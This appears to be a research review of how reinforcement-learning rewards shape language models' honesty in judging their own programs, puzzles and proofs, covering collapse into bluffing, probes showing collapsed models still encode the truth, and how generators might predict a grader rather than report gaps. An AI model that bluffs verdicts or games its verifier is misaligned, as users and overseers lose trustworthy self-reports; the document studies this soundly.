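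Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar boundary when training a model to choose a safe option. In a maze task, a small network received a reward of 1 for reaching a difficult goal and a smaller reward for retreating to an easy safe square. When the smaller reward was 0.3 or more, the network soon retreated every time, and when it was 0.1, the network almost never did. It learned a useful mixture of the two behaviors only when the smaller reward was below its success rate at reaching the goal.

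They trace the collapse to shrinking updates, since a model that almost always retreats produces few successes to learn from. They change the training objective so that it still pushes strongly towards success when success is rare. On AIME competition problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points compared with ordinary training. The collapse therefore results from the usual objective as well as from the payoffs.

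### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The baseline covers only buggy programs, but the model also trains on correct ones, for which "buggy" is always wrong and "correct" earns b. Because the model uses the same two verdicts for both kinds of program, learning to label correct programs "correct" also makes it label buggy ones "correct" more often.

Bottman and Oblomkov calculate how strong this pull is. Let *h* be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. On average, its GRPO group pushes the model towards "buggy" in proportion to

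h(1 − h) × (average reward for "buggy" − reward for "correct")

The factor h(1 − h) is 1/4 when the verdict is a coin flip and 0 when the model always gives the same verdict. The difference in reward is pr − b for a buggy program and −b for a correct one. Let W<sub>flawed</sub> be the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and W<sub>sound</sub> the sum over the correct ones. Let *u* be how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. The total push towards "buggy" on buggy programs is then proportional to

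W<sub>flawed</sub> × (p̃r − b) − u × W<sub>sound</sub> × c

Here *c* is how much less the wrong verdict earns than the right one on a sound item, which for Python is simply b. The weighted success rate p̃ counts a program more if the model still gives both verdicts on it. Dividing by W<sub>flawed</sub> × b gives the corrected condition for honesty to rise:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = u × (W<sub>sound</sub> × c) / (W<sub>flawed</sub> × b)

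The researchers measured *u* by comparing the gradients, the directions in which each kind of program would move the model's weights. For the Qwen coder, *u* was 0.89 and W<sub>sound</sub>/W<sub>flawed</sub> was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. The weighted success rate was 0.67, slightly lower than the plain rate of 0.735. In terms of the plain rate, honesty should therefore rise from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1.

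The extra requirement is temporary. As the model settles on "correct" for the correct programs, W<sub>sound</sub> shrinks, κ falls towards 0, and the threshold returns to 1. A run with a ratio between 1 and 1 + κ should first move towards bluffing and then recover, provided the model has not stopped attempting counterexamples by then.

The Python runs followed this pattern. Before training, the Qwen coder identified 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones, while Phi identified 65% and 74%.

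| Model and pr/b | Buggy programs identified, lowest point in training | Buggy programs identified at the end | Correct programs identified at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen coder, 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| Qwen coder, 2.00 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen coder, 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| Phi, 0.95 | 1% | 3% | 100% |
| Phi, 1.25 | 7% | 49% | 94% |
| Phi, 2.00 | 47% | 66% | 78% |
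| Phi, 3.00 | 72% | 87% | 52% |

At step 40, the Qwen coder identified no buggy programs at a ratio of either 0.95 or 1.25. The two runs would have looked equally hopeless then, but by step 100 one had recovered to 39% and the other was still at 0. The Phi run at 1.25 was also still recovering when it ended at step 200.

The dip was milder in depth-2 Datalog. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honest verdicts fell from 99% to 84–94%, then rose to 94–98%. The training samples first met the condition for recovery between steps 11 and 18, but honesty only started to rise between steps 29 and 34. Part of this delay comes from the optimiser, which averages past updates, so the early push towards bluffing still affects later ones.

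Bottman and Oblomkov tested the explanation directly by removing the correct programs from the coder's training at a ratio of 1.25, which sets κ to 0. After ten steps, the coder identified 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. By step 30, however, it also called every correct program buggy. The correct programs had caused the dip, but they had also kept the coder from calling everything buggy.

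### Recovery just below the threshold

If a run starts with a ratio below 1, training favours bluffing in every mixed group. The run can still recover if the model gets better at producing valid evidence before it stops attempting to, which Bottman and Oblomkov call the race.

An experiment tested the idea by comparing the checker with a lottery. In the lottery runs, an honest verdict on an underivable puzzle earned *r* with probability *p*, whether or not its refutation was valid. At the start of training, the checker and the lottery gave the same average reward, but only the checker rewarded better refutations.

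On depth-2 Datalog at a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% in all four checked runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. In the checked runs, the success rate on new puzzles rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.06. By the end of training, the checked models' refutations were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's, and only about one of those points came from attempting easier puzzles.

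Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five checked runs survived, two collapsed and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. Because the lottery had the same initial reward, this is good evidence that the checker caused the difference.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why random rewards don't improve the evidence. In their model of GRPO, accuracy rises only if the grader rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, and falls if it rewards wrong answers more often. They saw both effects when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. Random rewards go to valid and invalid refutations equally often, so they push the model towards neither.

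The checker can rescue only runs that start close to the threshold. At a ratio of 0.80, every checked run on depth-2 Datalog collapsed. At 0.93, one of two survived, although the two looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple simulation of the race to runs at other ratios. It gave a checked run at 0.93 a 15% to 59% chance of recovery, depending on how they modelled the optimiser. For depth-3 Datalog at 0.92, they recorded their predictions before the runs finished. The simulation gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none of the three did. They ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the three lottery runs ended near 0.

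### Paying too much for reported flaws

The baseline implies that raising r can only help. But just as correct programs pull the model towards "correct" on buggy ones, buggy programs pull it towards "buggy" on correct ones. If reporting bugs pays too well, the second effect wins. This happens when

p̃r/b > 1 + (W<sub>sound</sub> × c) / (u′ × W<sub>flawed</sub> × b)

where *u*′ measures how strongly updates on buggy programs move the verdict on correct ones. For both Python models, the measured gradients put this ceiling at a plain ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2.

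At a ratio of 2, both models recognised correct programs about as well as before training. At 3, both called about half of the correct programs buggy by the end of training, and the Qwen coder had accepted only 13% of them at an earlier point. The coder's accuracy, averaged over correct and buggy programs, was 73% before training, 76.5% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% after training at 3. The higher payoff produced more reports of real bugs but worse judgment overall. Each model was trained only once at each ratio, so the results are better evidence that a ceiling exists than of exactly where it is.

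The ceiling is only slightly above the ratio of 2.1 needed to avoid the dip, so a developer training these models would have to accept some early bluffing or risk many false alarms. The ceiling was less of a problem in Datalog, because a valid proof of a derivable goal earned 1, so training still pushed strongly towards the right verdict on derivable puzzles.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, found a similar trade-off in Arbiter, a code judge with 35 billion parameters. On harder problems, an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.8% to 81.0%, but lowered the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted from 76.7% to 62.9%. The team left the penalty out of the final version.

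Bottman and Oblomkov also see a parallel in *Euston* (2026), in which Cheng, Dai and Sun trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical statements. After training, the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. However, the original model often ran out of space before giving a verdict. The reported accuracies imply that it judged only about 60% of the true statements and called about 65% of those false, while the trained model judged nearly all of them and called about 52% false. The increase therefore came from giving more verdicts, so the result is weak evidence for a ceiling.

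### Paying generously first

A model that has already learned to produce good evidence can stay honest at a reward so low that a model still learning to do this would collapse into bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a generous reward for checked evidence and cutting it later. The cut should be safe once the model's current success rate, p<sub>t</sub>, satisfies p<sub>t</sub>r/b > 1 at the lower reward.

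For depth-2 Datalog, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate to 0.87. They then cut r to the level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. Because the success rate had risen, the same r now gave a ratio of 1.06, and the model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. It bluffed again in about 8% of its responses between steps 21 and 60 after the cut, but attempts at refutation usually earned more, and bluffing declined.

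When the generous phase used the lottery, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the cut, the model's honesty fell to 29%, then recovered to 83% under the checker. So the model could recover even after starting below a ratio of 1, but improving the evidence first avoided the drop.

The benefit was larger at depth 3, where the generous phase was the pre-training with b = 0. At the same later payoff, the pre-trained model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended at 78–82%. The original model fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The pre-trained model had 200 extra steps of training, which somewhat favours the schedule in this comparison. All three runs also started from the same pre-trained model, so they don't show how reliably the first phase works.

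### What the collapsed models still represented

A wrong verdict is a bluff only if the model has information that the verdict is wrong. To look for this information, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted the probe to distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles using the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. It was 99% accurate for the depth-2 model. They then applied it unchanged to the models after reinforcement learning.

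In the ten collapsed runs that started from this model, the trained models called nearly every puzzle derivable, but the probe could still separate derivable puzzles from underivable ones using the models' activations. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random derivable puzzle higher than a random underivable one, was between 0.92 and 0.99. Guessing would give 0.5.

This makes it unlikely that the models had lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart. But the probe's scores for the underivable puzzles had moved towards those for the derivable ones. With its original cutoff, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, matching the models' wrong answers. A probe can also detect information that a model doesn't use when it answers. The result fits bluffing better than ignorance, but it doesn't show that the models relied on the true verdict when they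 chose a false one.

### What carries over to proofs

Proofs have a similar asymmetry: a reader can check a named gap by looking at one step, but failing to find a gap does not show that the proof is complete. Shao and colleagues note that reviewing a reported issue is easier than finding one, and that language models need fewer examples to learn to do it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses this difference in a proof checker that proposes errors and rejects a solution only when a separate check confirms at least one of them.

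The biggest difference is that a bluff earns DeepSeek's agreement reward only if the verifier misses the flaw too, rather than earning a fixed amount every time. In the earlier example, where the verifier misses a fatal flaw one time in five, naming the flaw earns more than bluffing as long as the critique scores above 0.25 on average. That is a much easier condition than those in most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments.

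Arbiter's training is closer to DeepSeek's in this respect. Deng and colleagues give the full reward for "accepted" only when tests agree, and almost no reward for "unaccepted" without a working counterexample. They first tried rewarding the verdict alone, on training data in which 85% of the programs were faulty. The model largely stopped testing programs (its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one), and its accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. With the evidence-based reward, it found counterexamples for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%, and its verdict accuracy on a test set of correct and faulty programs rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. So rewarding checkable evidence can work in a model ten times larger than Bottman and Oblomkov's, at least when a false "accepted" gets no reward.

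The race also gives a reason to train a proof generator as a verifier first, as DeepSeek does. A generator that can locate flaws gets more reward for its early attempts to report them, so it is less likely to stop reporting them before it improves. The ceiling suggests that a developer who raises the reward for admitted gaps should also check how often the generator starts reporting gaps in sound proofs. No one has measured either effect in a proof generator.

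The exact thresholds from these experiments are unsuitable for proofs for several reasons. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. They judged puzzles and programs that someone else had supplied, whereas a proof generator can change the proof it is about to judge, by repairing it or by hiding its weakest step. The version of GRPO that DeepSeek cites also divides advantages by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov didn't do. They calculate that this division would move the depth-2 Datalog threshold from about 1 to 0.77, but they didn't train a model to test it.

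Their checkers were also exact, whereas a meta-verifier can accept an invented gap or reject a real one. The average error rate alone may not predict the result. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a grader that wrongly accepted numerical answers on only one side of the true value did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. If a meta-verifier reliably accepts one kind of vague complaint, a generator could learn to make that complaint about every proof, and its measured success rate would rise even though it got no better at finding gaps.

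## What have experiments shown about self-assessment after training?

DeepSeek's evidence that its generator learned to judge its own proofs is mainly a selection test and a remark about the problems the generator failed to solve. Neither isolates the effect of the agreement reward. Experiments on final-answer problems compare training with and without a reward for self-assessment, but they use much smaller models, and the work being assessed is easier to check.

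### DeepSeek's selection test

Shao and colleagues tested the finished generator on the 31 problems of the 2024 IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the contest's problems come. They ran the revision loop described earlier in 32 independent threads per problem, with up to eight attempts per thread. The team's final verifier then graded each thread's last proof 32 times, and a majority vote determined the score.

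The researchers compared the average score across all threads with the score of one proof per problem, which they chose using the generator's assessments of its own proofs. The chosen proofs scored well above the average. The average also rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. They conclude that the generator can "reliably differentiate between high-quality and flawed proofs".

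The test shows that the self-verdicts contain information about the verifier's scores, because choosing by random verdicts would have given roughly the average score. But selection can work well even when many verdicts are wrong. Suppose 8 of the 32 proofs for a problem are sound, and the generator gives a 1 to all of those and to half of the 24 flawed ones. Choosing at random among the 20 proofs with a verdict of 1 finds a sound proof 40% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing among all 32, even though 12 of the 20 proofs that the generator called complete are flawed. A reader with a single proof needs to know how often a verdict of 1 is wrong, which the selection test doesn't measure.

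The gain from further attempts is also ambiguous, because some of it might come from the extra computation in each attempt and not from a correct diagnosis. Shao and colleagues don't report a comparison in which the generator revises its proofs without seeing its self-analyses.

Using the verifier as the scorer weakens the evidence further. If the generator and the verifier miss the same error in a proof, the selection test counts the generator's mistaken self-assessment as correct. The result is therefore good evidence that the generator agrees with the verifier, but weaker evidence that its self-assessments are right.

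Human experts graded the DeepSeek proofs from the compute-intensive search, in which the generator checks each proof 64 times. They judged that the system fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the 2025 IMO, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam. The proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues write that, for problems it did not fully solve, the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs".

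This evidence is better in one respect, because people outside the training loop decided which proofs were sound. However, only four problems in these contests were not fully solved, and "typically" leaves unclear how many flawed proofs went undetected. Critiquing a proof 64 times is also a different task from giving the single self-verdict that the agreement reward trains. A generator could overrate a flawed proof in the response that contains it and still find the flaw in one of 64 fresh readings.

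### Three possible sources of the skill

The generator's skill at self-assessment could come from the agreement reward, from its earlier training as a verifier, or from the prompt, which contains the scoring criteria and an instruction to report flaws faithfully. DeepSeek could have separated these causes by keeping the starting weights and the prompt but setting β, the weight of the self-analysis, to 0, but Shao and colleagues report no such run. They also give no table comparing self-verdicts with expert grades, which would show the rate of false claims, and no calibration curve showing what share of the proofs at each self-verdict are sound.

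The researchers introduced the self-assessment reward after seeing a generator overrate its proofs, but they don't say whether that generator had started from the verifier's weights. If it had, those weights alone were not enough to produce good self-assessment.

### NVIDIA's system without the reward

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NVIDIA adapted Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, to write olympiad proofs. The team trained one specialist version by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. They largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but removed the reward for self-analysis (α = 1, β = 0). They give no reason for removing it, and their list of ideas that failed to help covers proof selection and revision, not training rewards. They also don't compare the result with a run that kept the reward, so the paper doesn't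 show what effect removing it had.

NVIDIA's standard prompt repeats DeepSeek's almost word for word, including the warning against cheating, and still requires the model to assess each proof it writes. This self-assessment no longer affects the training reward, and the contest system uses separate judgments to decide which proofs to keep. The team used self-assessment only as the last tie-breaker in a ranking rule that it tried and rejected.

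A second specialist learned to judge proofs by imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned it on 414,890 examples written by that model. About 70% of these were critiques of proofs or checks of such critiques. They kept examples of proof writing only if they included a self-evaluation.

They later tested all three versions of the model as verifiers on 300 proofs. Each version judged every proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight scores were 1. The researchers counted a proof as correct if it received full marks from a jury of three outside models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

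| Version of Nemotron 3 Ultra | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| After reinforcement learning with β = 0 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| After fine-tuning on proofs and critiques | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The model became a much stricter judge after reinforcement learning without a reward for judging, but the table doesn't show whether it became better at distinguishing sound proofs from flawed ones. The sample makes the specialists look especially strict, because a panel of the two specialists had already rejected 275 of the 300 proofs. The test also used a separate verification prompt and proofs from all three versions of the model, so it doesn't measure the self-verdicts that training no longer rewarded.

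The complete system entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It earned full marks on four of the six problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own verifier estimated a total of about 32 points during the contest, and the jury of three outside models later gave about the same estimate. Both estimates were too high because they imply about four points in total for Problems 3 and 6, while the official graders gave two.

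Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that model-based verifiers share. The jury used models from three other companies and took the lowest of their scores, so neither NVIDIA's training nor a single lenient judge explains the difference. The same problem could affect DeepSeek's selection test, where a verifier much more closely related to the generator assigned the scores.

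The system judged whether a proof was complete more accurately than it estimated points, because it overestimated partial credit. It accepted a proof only when the two specialists gave it a 1 in all 16 judgments. It accepted proofs only for the four problems that earned full marks, and was still searching for acceptable proofs of Problems 3 and 6 when time ran out.

Such a mistake did occur on the 30 problems the team used for development. The system accepted proofs for 25 of them, and the jury gave 23 of these proofs full marks. Another lost a point for a formality. The last received 0 because it assumed that one could rearrange columns freely, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. All three versions of Nemotron had given this proof a 1 in all eight of their judgments, so more readings by these models would probably not have caught the error.

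### Other proof models

DeepSeek reused the reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2 to train V3.2-Speciale, but it may not have kept the weight of 0.24 for the self-analysis. Two outside teams used proofs or grades from DeepSeekMath-V2 without adopting its reward for self-verdicts.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each proof 0 or 1. SU-01 first learned to check its work by imitating critiques and repairs from V3.2-Speciale. During reinforcement learning, when fewer than half of its attempts at a problem succeeded, the researchers had SU-01 criticise failed proofs and write better ones. The grader scored the new proof, so a critique earned reward only by helping SU-01 repair the old one. Under DeepSeek's formula, however, an accurate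 critique of a failed proof earns reward even if no repair follows.

After training, SU-01 writes a proof, looks for errors and revises until the proof repeatedly passes its own check or the budget runs out. Human experts gave it 35 of 42 points with this loop on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Without the loop it scored 21 and 15, but automatic graders gave those scores, so the gain is approximate. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems, the loop raised its score from 57.6% to 70.2%. SU-01's one failure at the 2025 IMO, on Problem 6, also relied on an invalid rearrangement of columns, the kind of error that NVIDIA's verifiers missed.

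In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including some incorrect ones, and then trained it with GRPO. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B graded each proof using a marking scheme for that problem, and the reward contained no term for the model's verdict on its own proof.

QED-Nano scored 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench with a single attempt. With DeepSeek's search procedure, which alternates between writing and checking, it scored 54.0% using about 17 times as many tokens. With another procedure, which combines summaries of several parallel attempts, it scored 56.9% using about 22 times as many. A large gain from a write-and-check loop is weak evidence that a model judges its own proofs accurately, since a method that doesn't rely on those judgments can produce a similar gain.

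Qu and colleagues also had an experienced evaluator check Gemini 3 Pro's automatic grades on a sample of proofs. The evaluator agreed with most of the grades, though some were slightly too high, and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader. The only large disagreement was over a long calculation for Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO. The evaluator judged the calculation incorrect because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

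| Model | Reward for the self-verdict | Other training in checking proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Yes, with β = 0.24 | Starts from a trained verifier |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, reinforcement-learning version | No, β = 0 | None in this stage |
| SU-01 | No | Imitates critiques and practises repairs |
| QED-Nano | No | Imitates DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs |

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another strong proof model from NVIDIA, with 30 billion parameters. A human grader gave it 35 points on the 2025 IMO, and it scored 72.9 on IMO-ProofBench. Neither score measures how accurately the model judges its own proofs.

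The results from NVIDIA, SU-01 and QED-Nano show that a model can write strong proofs, and benefit from checking them, without an agreement reward. They don't rule out that the reward serves its original purpose of making self-assessments accurate, because all three teams measured the quality of the final proofs, not whether the verdict in the first response was truthful. A developer with enough computing power can ignore a poor self-verdict and run dozens of separate checks, but a user who receives one response has only the verdict that comes with it.

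### Self-assessment when the answer is known

Problems with a final answer allow a cleaner test, because an answer key shows whether a model's verdict on its own solution is right. Pan and colleagues developed FABSVer, a method that trains a model to solve a problem and assess its solution in one pass. They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using training problems from the harder levels of the MATH dataset. They compared it with RISE, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that also trains both skills together but has the model check each solution in a separate pass. Both methods used the same starting models and training problems.

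Before training, the three models correctly judged 20.2%, 25.3% and 50.5% of their own solutions, on average over five benchmarks. Comparing later results with these figures overstates the improvement, because the two smaller models often failed to produce the required format. Models trained only to solve problems are a better comparison. The last column of the table shows how accurate each model would have been if it had called all its solutions incorrect, calculated from the share of problems it solved.

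| Model size | Training | Problems solved | Self-verdicts correct | Correct if it always said "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solving only | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
| 1.5 billion | RISE | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 1.5 billion | FABSVer | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 3 billion | Solving only | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| 3 billion | RISE | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 3 billion | FABSVer | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
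| 7 billion | Solving only | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| 7 billion | RISE | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |
| 7 billion | FABSVer | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

Models trained only to solve problems judged their own answers barely more accurately than if they had called every answer correct, which would give an accuracy equal to the share of problems solved. Rewarding the verdict raised the accuracy of verdicts by 23 to 53 points and did not reduce the share of problems solved. Pan and colleagues took the results for RISE and for solving-only training from the RISE paper, so small differences between the methods may reflect differences in testing.

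Much of the smallest model's improvement could come from learning that it is usually wrong. With RISE, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than if it had called every answer incorrect. With FABSVer, it did 6 points better, and the 7-billion-parameter model did 18 points better. By this measure, the largest model learned the most about which of its answers were wrong, even though its raw accuracy is the lowest of the three.

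Self-assessment accuracy also varied with the type of problem. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, the 7-billion FABSVer model solved 77.4% of the problems and judged 88.3% of its solutions correctly. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, it solved 35.4% and judged only 47.5% of its solutions correctly, while calling every solution incorrect would have been right 64.6% of the time. The two smaller models also judged their Minerva solutions less accurately than this strategy would have.

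Early in training, FABSVer models labelled almost every answer correct. Their reward for verdicts still rose, because more of their answers were right. They began to identify their errors only when their answers improved more slowly. An early rise in the verdict reward therefore doesn't show that a model is learning to assess itself. The training also used a reference model to limit how far the weights could move, and Pan and colleagues reset it every four passes through the data. Without these resets, the verdicts were 1.7 to 6.2 points less accurate.

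Yang and colleagues tested LaSeR, which derives a confidence score from one token after the solution, by training three models on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems. They calculated the accuracy of each model's verdicts separately for its correct and incorrect solutions, then took the harmonic mean of the two, called F1. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

| Starting model | F1 before training | F1 after solving only | F1 with LaSeR | Solved after solving only | Solved with LaSeR |
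|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 15.7 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 30.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 49.2 | 79.6 | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 43.3 | 38.8 | 77.6 | 45.0% | 45.5% |

These gains can't come from simply labelling most solutions "incorrect". On its own solutions, the Qwen model's F1 nearly matched that of a separate reward model ten times its size, which scored 80.0. An F1 near 80 still leaves many errors. For example, a model that correctly labels 90% of its correct solutions and 70% of its incorrect ones has an F1 of 79, but it approves 30% of the incorrect ones. The comparison also slightly favours LaSeR, because Yang and colleagues had to prompt the other models for a written verdict instead of reading a trained score.

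LaSeR's small gains in solving came partly from using the model's self-assessment as an additional reward for its solutions. Without that step, the share of problems solved changed by +1.6, −0.7 and +0.4 points compared with solving-only training, while self-assessment stayed about as good. So learning to assess itself had no clear effect on a model's ability to solve problems.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests whether training a model only to check solutions also makes it better at solving problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of three sizes for 1,000 steps on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems. They balanced the checking data so that half of the solutions were correct, which meant that a model giving the same verdict every time would earn only half the reward. They measured how accurately each model judged solutions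 written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Judging accuracy before training | After solving only | After checking only | Solved after solving only | Solved after checking only | Solved after alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

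For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, solving-only training barely changed its ability to judge, while checking-only training improved it by 17 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, both kinds of training improved this ability almost equally. The advantage of training directly on checking may therefore shrink as models grow, at least when they judge another model's work. The researchers didn't test larger models.

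The comparison of schedules is relevant to DeepSeek's decision to train the verifier first. At 7 billion parameters, training on checking first and then only on solving gave 38.7%, about the same as solving-only training. Alternating between the two tasks gave 40.3%, and mixing them within each step gave the lowest result of the three schedules, 37.2%. The mixed schedule is the closest of the three to DeepSeek's combined reward, although these models solved and checked in separate responses.

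Checking-only training also produced much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained only to solve, with almost the same accuracy. In another test, models had to continue partial solutions that contained inserted errors. The model trained in checking recovered from the errors more often, so the training helped it repair work in progress as well as grade finished answers.

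### From answers to proofs

Rewarding a model only for solving problems leaves its self-assessment poor, while directly rewarding accurate verdicts improves it. Of the experimental results, this is the most likely to carry over to proofs. FABSVer and LaSeR both show it in every model they tested, and it fits what Shao and colleagues saw in DeepSeek's generator before they changed its reward. The improvement in that generator could be much smaller, however, because it is far larger than the models in those two papers and has already trained as a verifier.

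The finding that the reward did not harm solving may also carry over to proofs, provided that the weights favour genuine attempts. But the experiments give little reason to expect the reward to improve proofs much, since solving improved by at most a few points and NVIDIA reached the gold-medal threshold without it. The stronger argument for an agreement reward is that it could make the verdicts more accurate.

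These levels of accuracy are unlikely to transfer to proofs. A model can check a final answer by solving the problem again, but to check a proof it has to find any step that fails. The labels are also less reliable, because they come from a verifier instead of an answer key. LaSeR provides some evidence on the effect of using a verifier. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on general reasoning questions, with a small language model as the verifier, F1 during training stayed between 65 and 70. They suggest that the noisy verifier and the model's weaker grasp of the subjects both limited F1, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

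Training on final answers could even teach a model to approve faulty proofs, because it earns reward for approving faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Such reasoning may be common on hard problems. Li and colleagues built SU-01 from a model that scored 69.3% on olympiad questions with a final answer but only 20.0% on IMO-ProofBench. The two sets contain different problems, but the gap suggests that a model trained to recognise right answers would often approve an incomplete proof.

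## Does the model report gaps or predict its grader?

A proof generator can earn the agreement reward by honest reporting, basing its verdict on its own information about the proof, or by grader prediction, basing its verdict on the score it expects. Both behaviours produce the same verdict when the generator and the verifier judge a proof correctly. Most results so far can't show which behaviour training produces, because they compare self-verdicts with a verifier's scores or with an answer key that is nearly always right.

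### Why agreement rates can't tell them apart

Suppose a generator writes 100 proofs, 60 flawed and 40 sound, and the verifier scores each one 0 or 1. The verifier accepts 12 of the flawed proofs and rejects 4 of the sound ones, so it is right about 84. A generator that always knows the truth and reports it agrees with the verifier on those 84. A generator that predicts the verifier perfectly agrees on all 100, but one that predicts 16 scores wrong also agrees on 84. We therefore can't tell from an 84% agreement rate alone whether the generator is reporting the truth or imperfectly predicting the verifier.

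A higher rate of agreement is slightly more informative. If the generator agrees with the verifier on 90 proofs, at least 6 of its verdicts must match a wrong score. But those verdicts may be honest mistakes that the generator shares with the verifier, particularly if it started from the verifier's weights, as DeepSeek's did.

Reporting gaps and predicting the grader give different self-assessments only when the verifier errs and the generator has information that the verifier's score is wrong. If the generator detected the gap in 5 of the 12 wrongly accepted proofs, only those 5 can show whether it reports gaps that the verifier misses.

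Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit on what training can reveal. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and possibly some incorrect ones. Training uses only the verifier's labels, so its record would be the same whether or not some accepted responses were wrong. A monitor that has only this record therefore cannot tell whether the verifier accepted any errors, even if the record includes the model's parameters and gradients. To find the accepted errors, a developer needs outside information, such as expert audits of some accepted responses.

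### What the verifier's errors pay

DeepSeek's weights determine the reward for each behaviour when the generator knows whether its proof is sound. The table assumes that a critique passes the meta-verifier's check unless it names a nonexistent flaw.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Reward for the honest verdict | Reward for matching the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Flawed | 1 (false pass) | 0.76 | 1.00 |
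| Sound | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sound | 0 (false alarm) | 0 | up to 0.24 |

When the grader wrongly passes a flawed proof, the generator loses 0.24 of its reward for admitting the gap, even if the meta-verifier confirms the gap. It loses less by understating the flaw, since rating the proof 0.5 can earn a reward of up to 0.88.

If the verifier wrongly rejects a sound proof, the proof writer gets no reward for calling the proof correct, while reporting a nonexistent flaw gets it up to 0.24. It gets the full 0.24 only if the meta-verifier confirms the flaw, and an accurate meta-verifier would give the report no credit. However, in DeepSeek's system the same model is both verifier and meta-verifier, so it may confirm the mistaken objection that led it to reject the proof.

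Standard GRPO can turn this modest difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts all four flawed proofs in a group, and the generator admits the flaw in only one of them. The rewards are 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.76. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the admission has an advantage of −1.73 and each false claim has 0.58. If the verifier had caught all four flaws, the lone admission would have had an advantage of +1.73.

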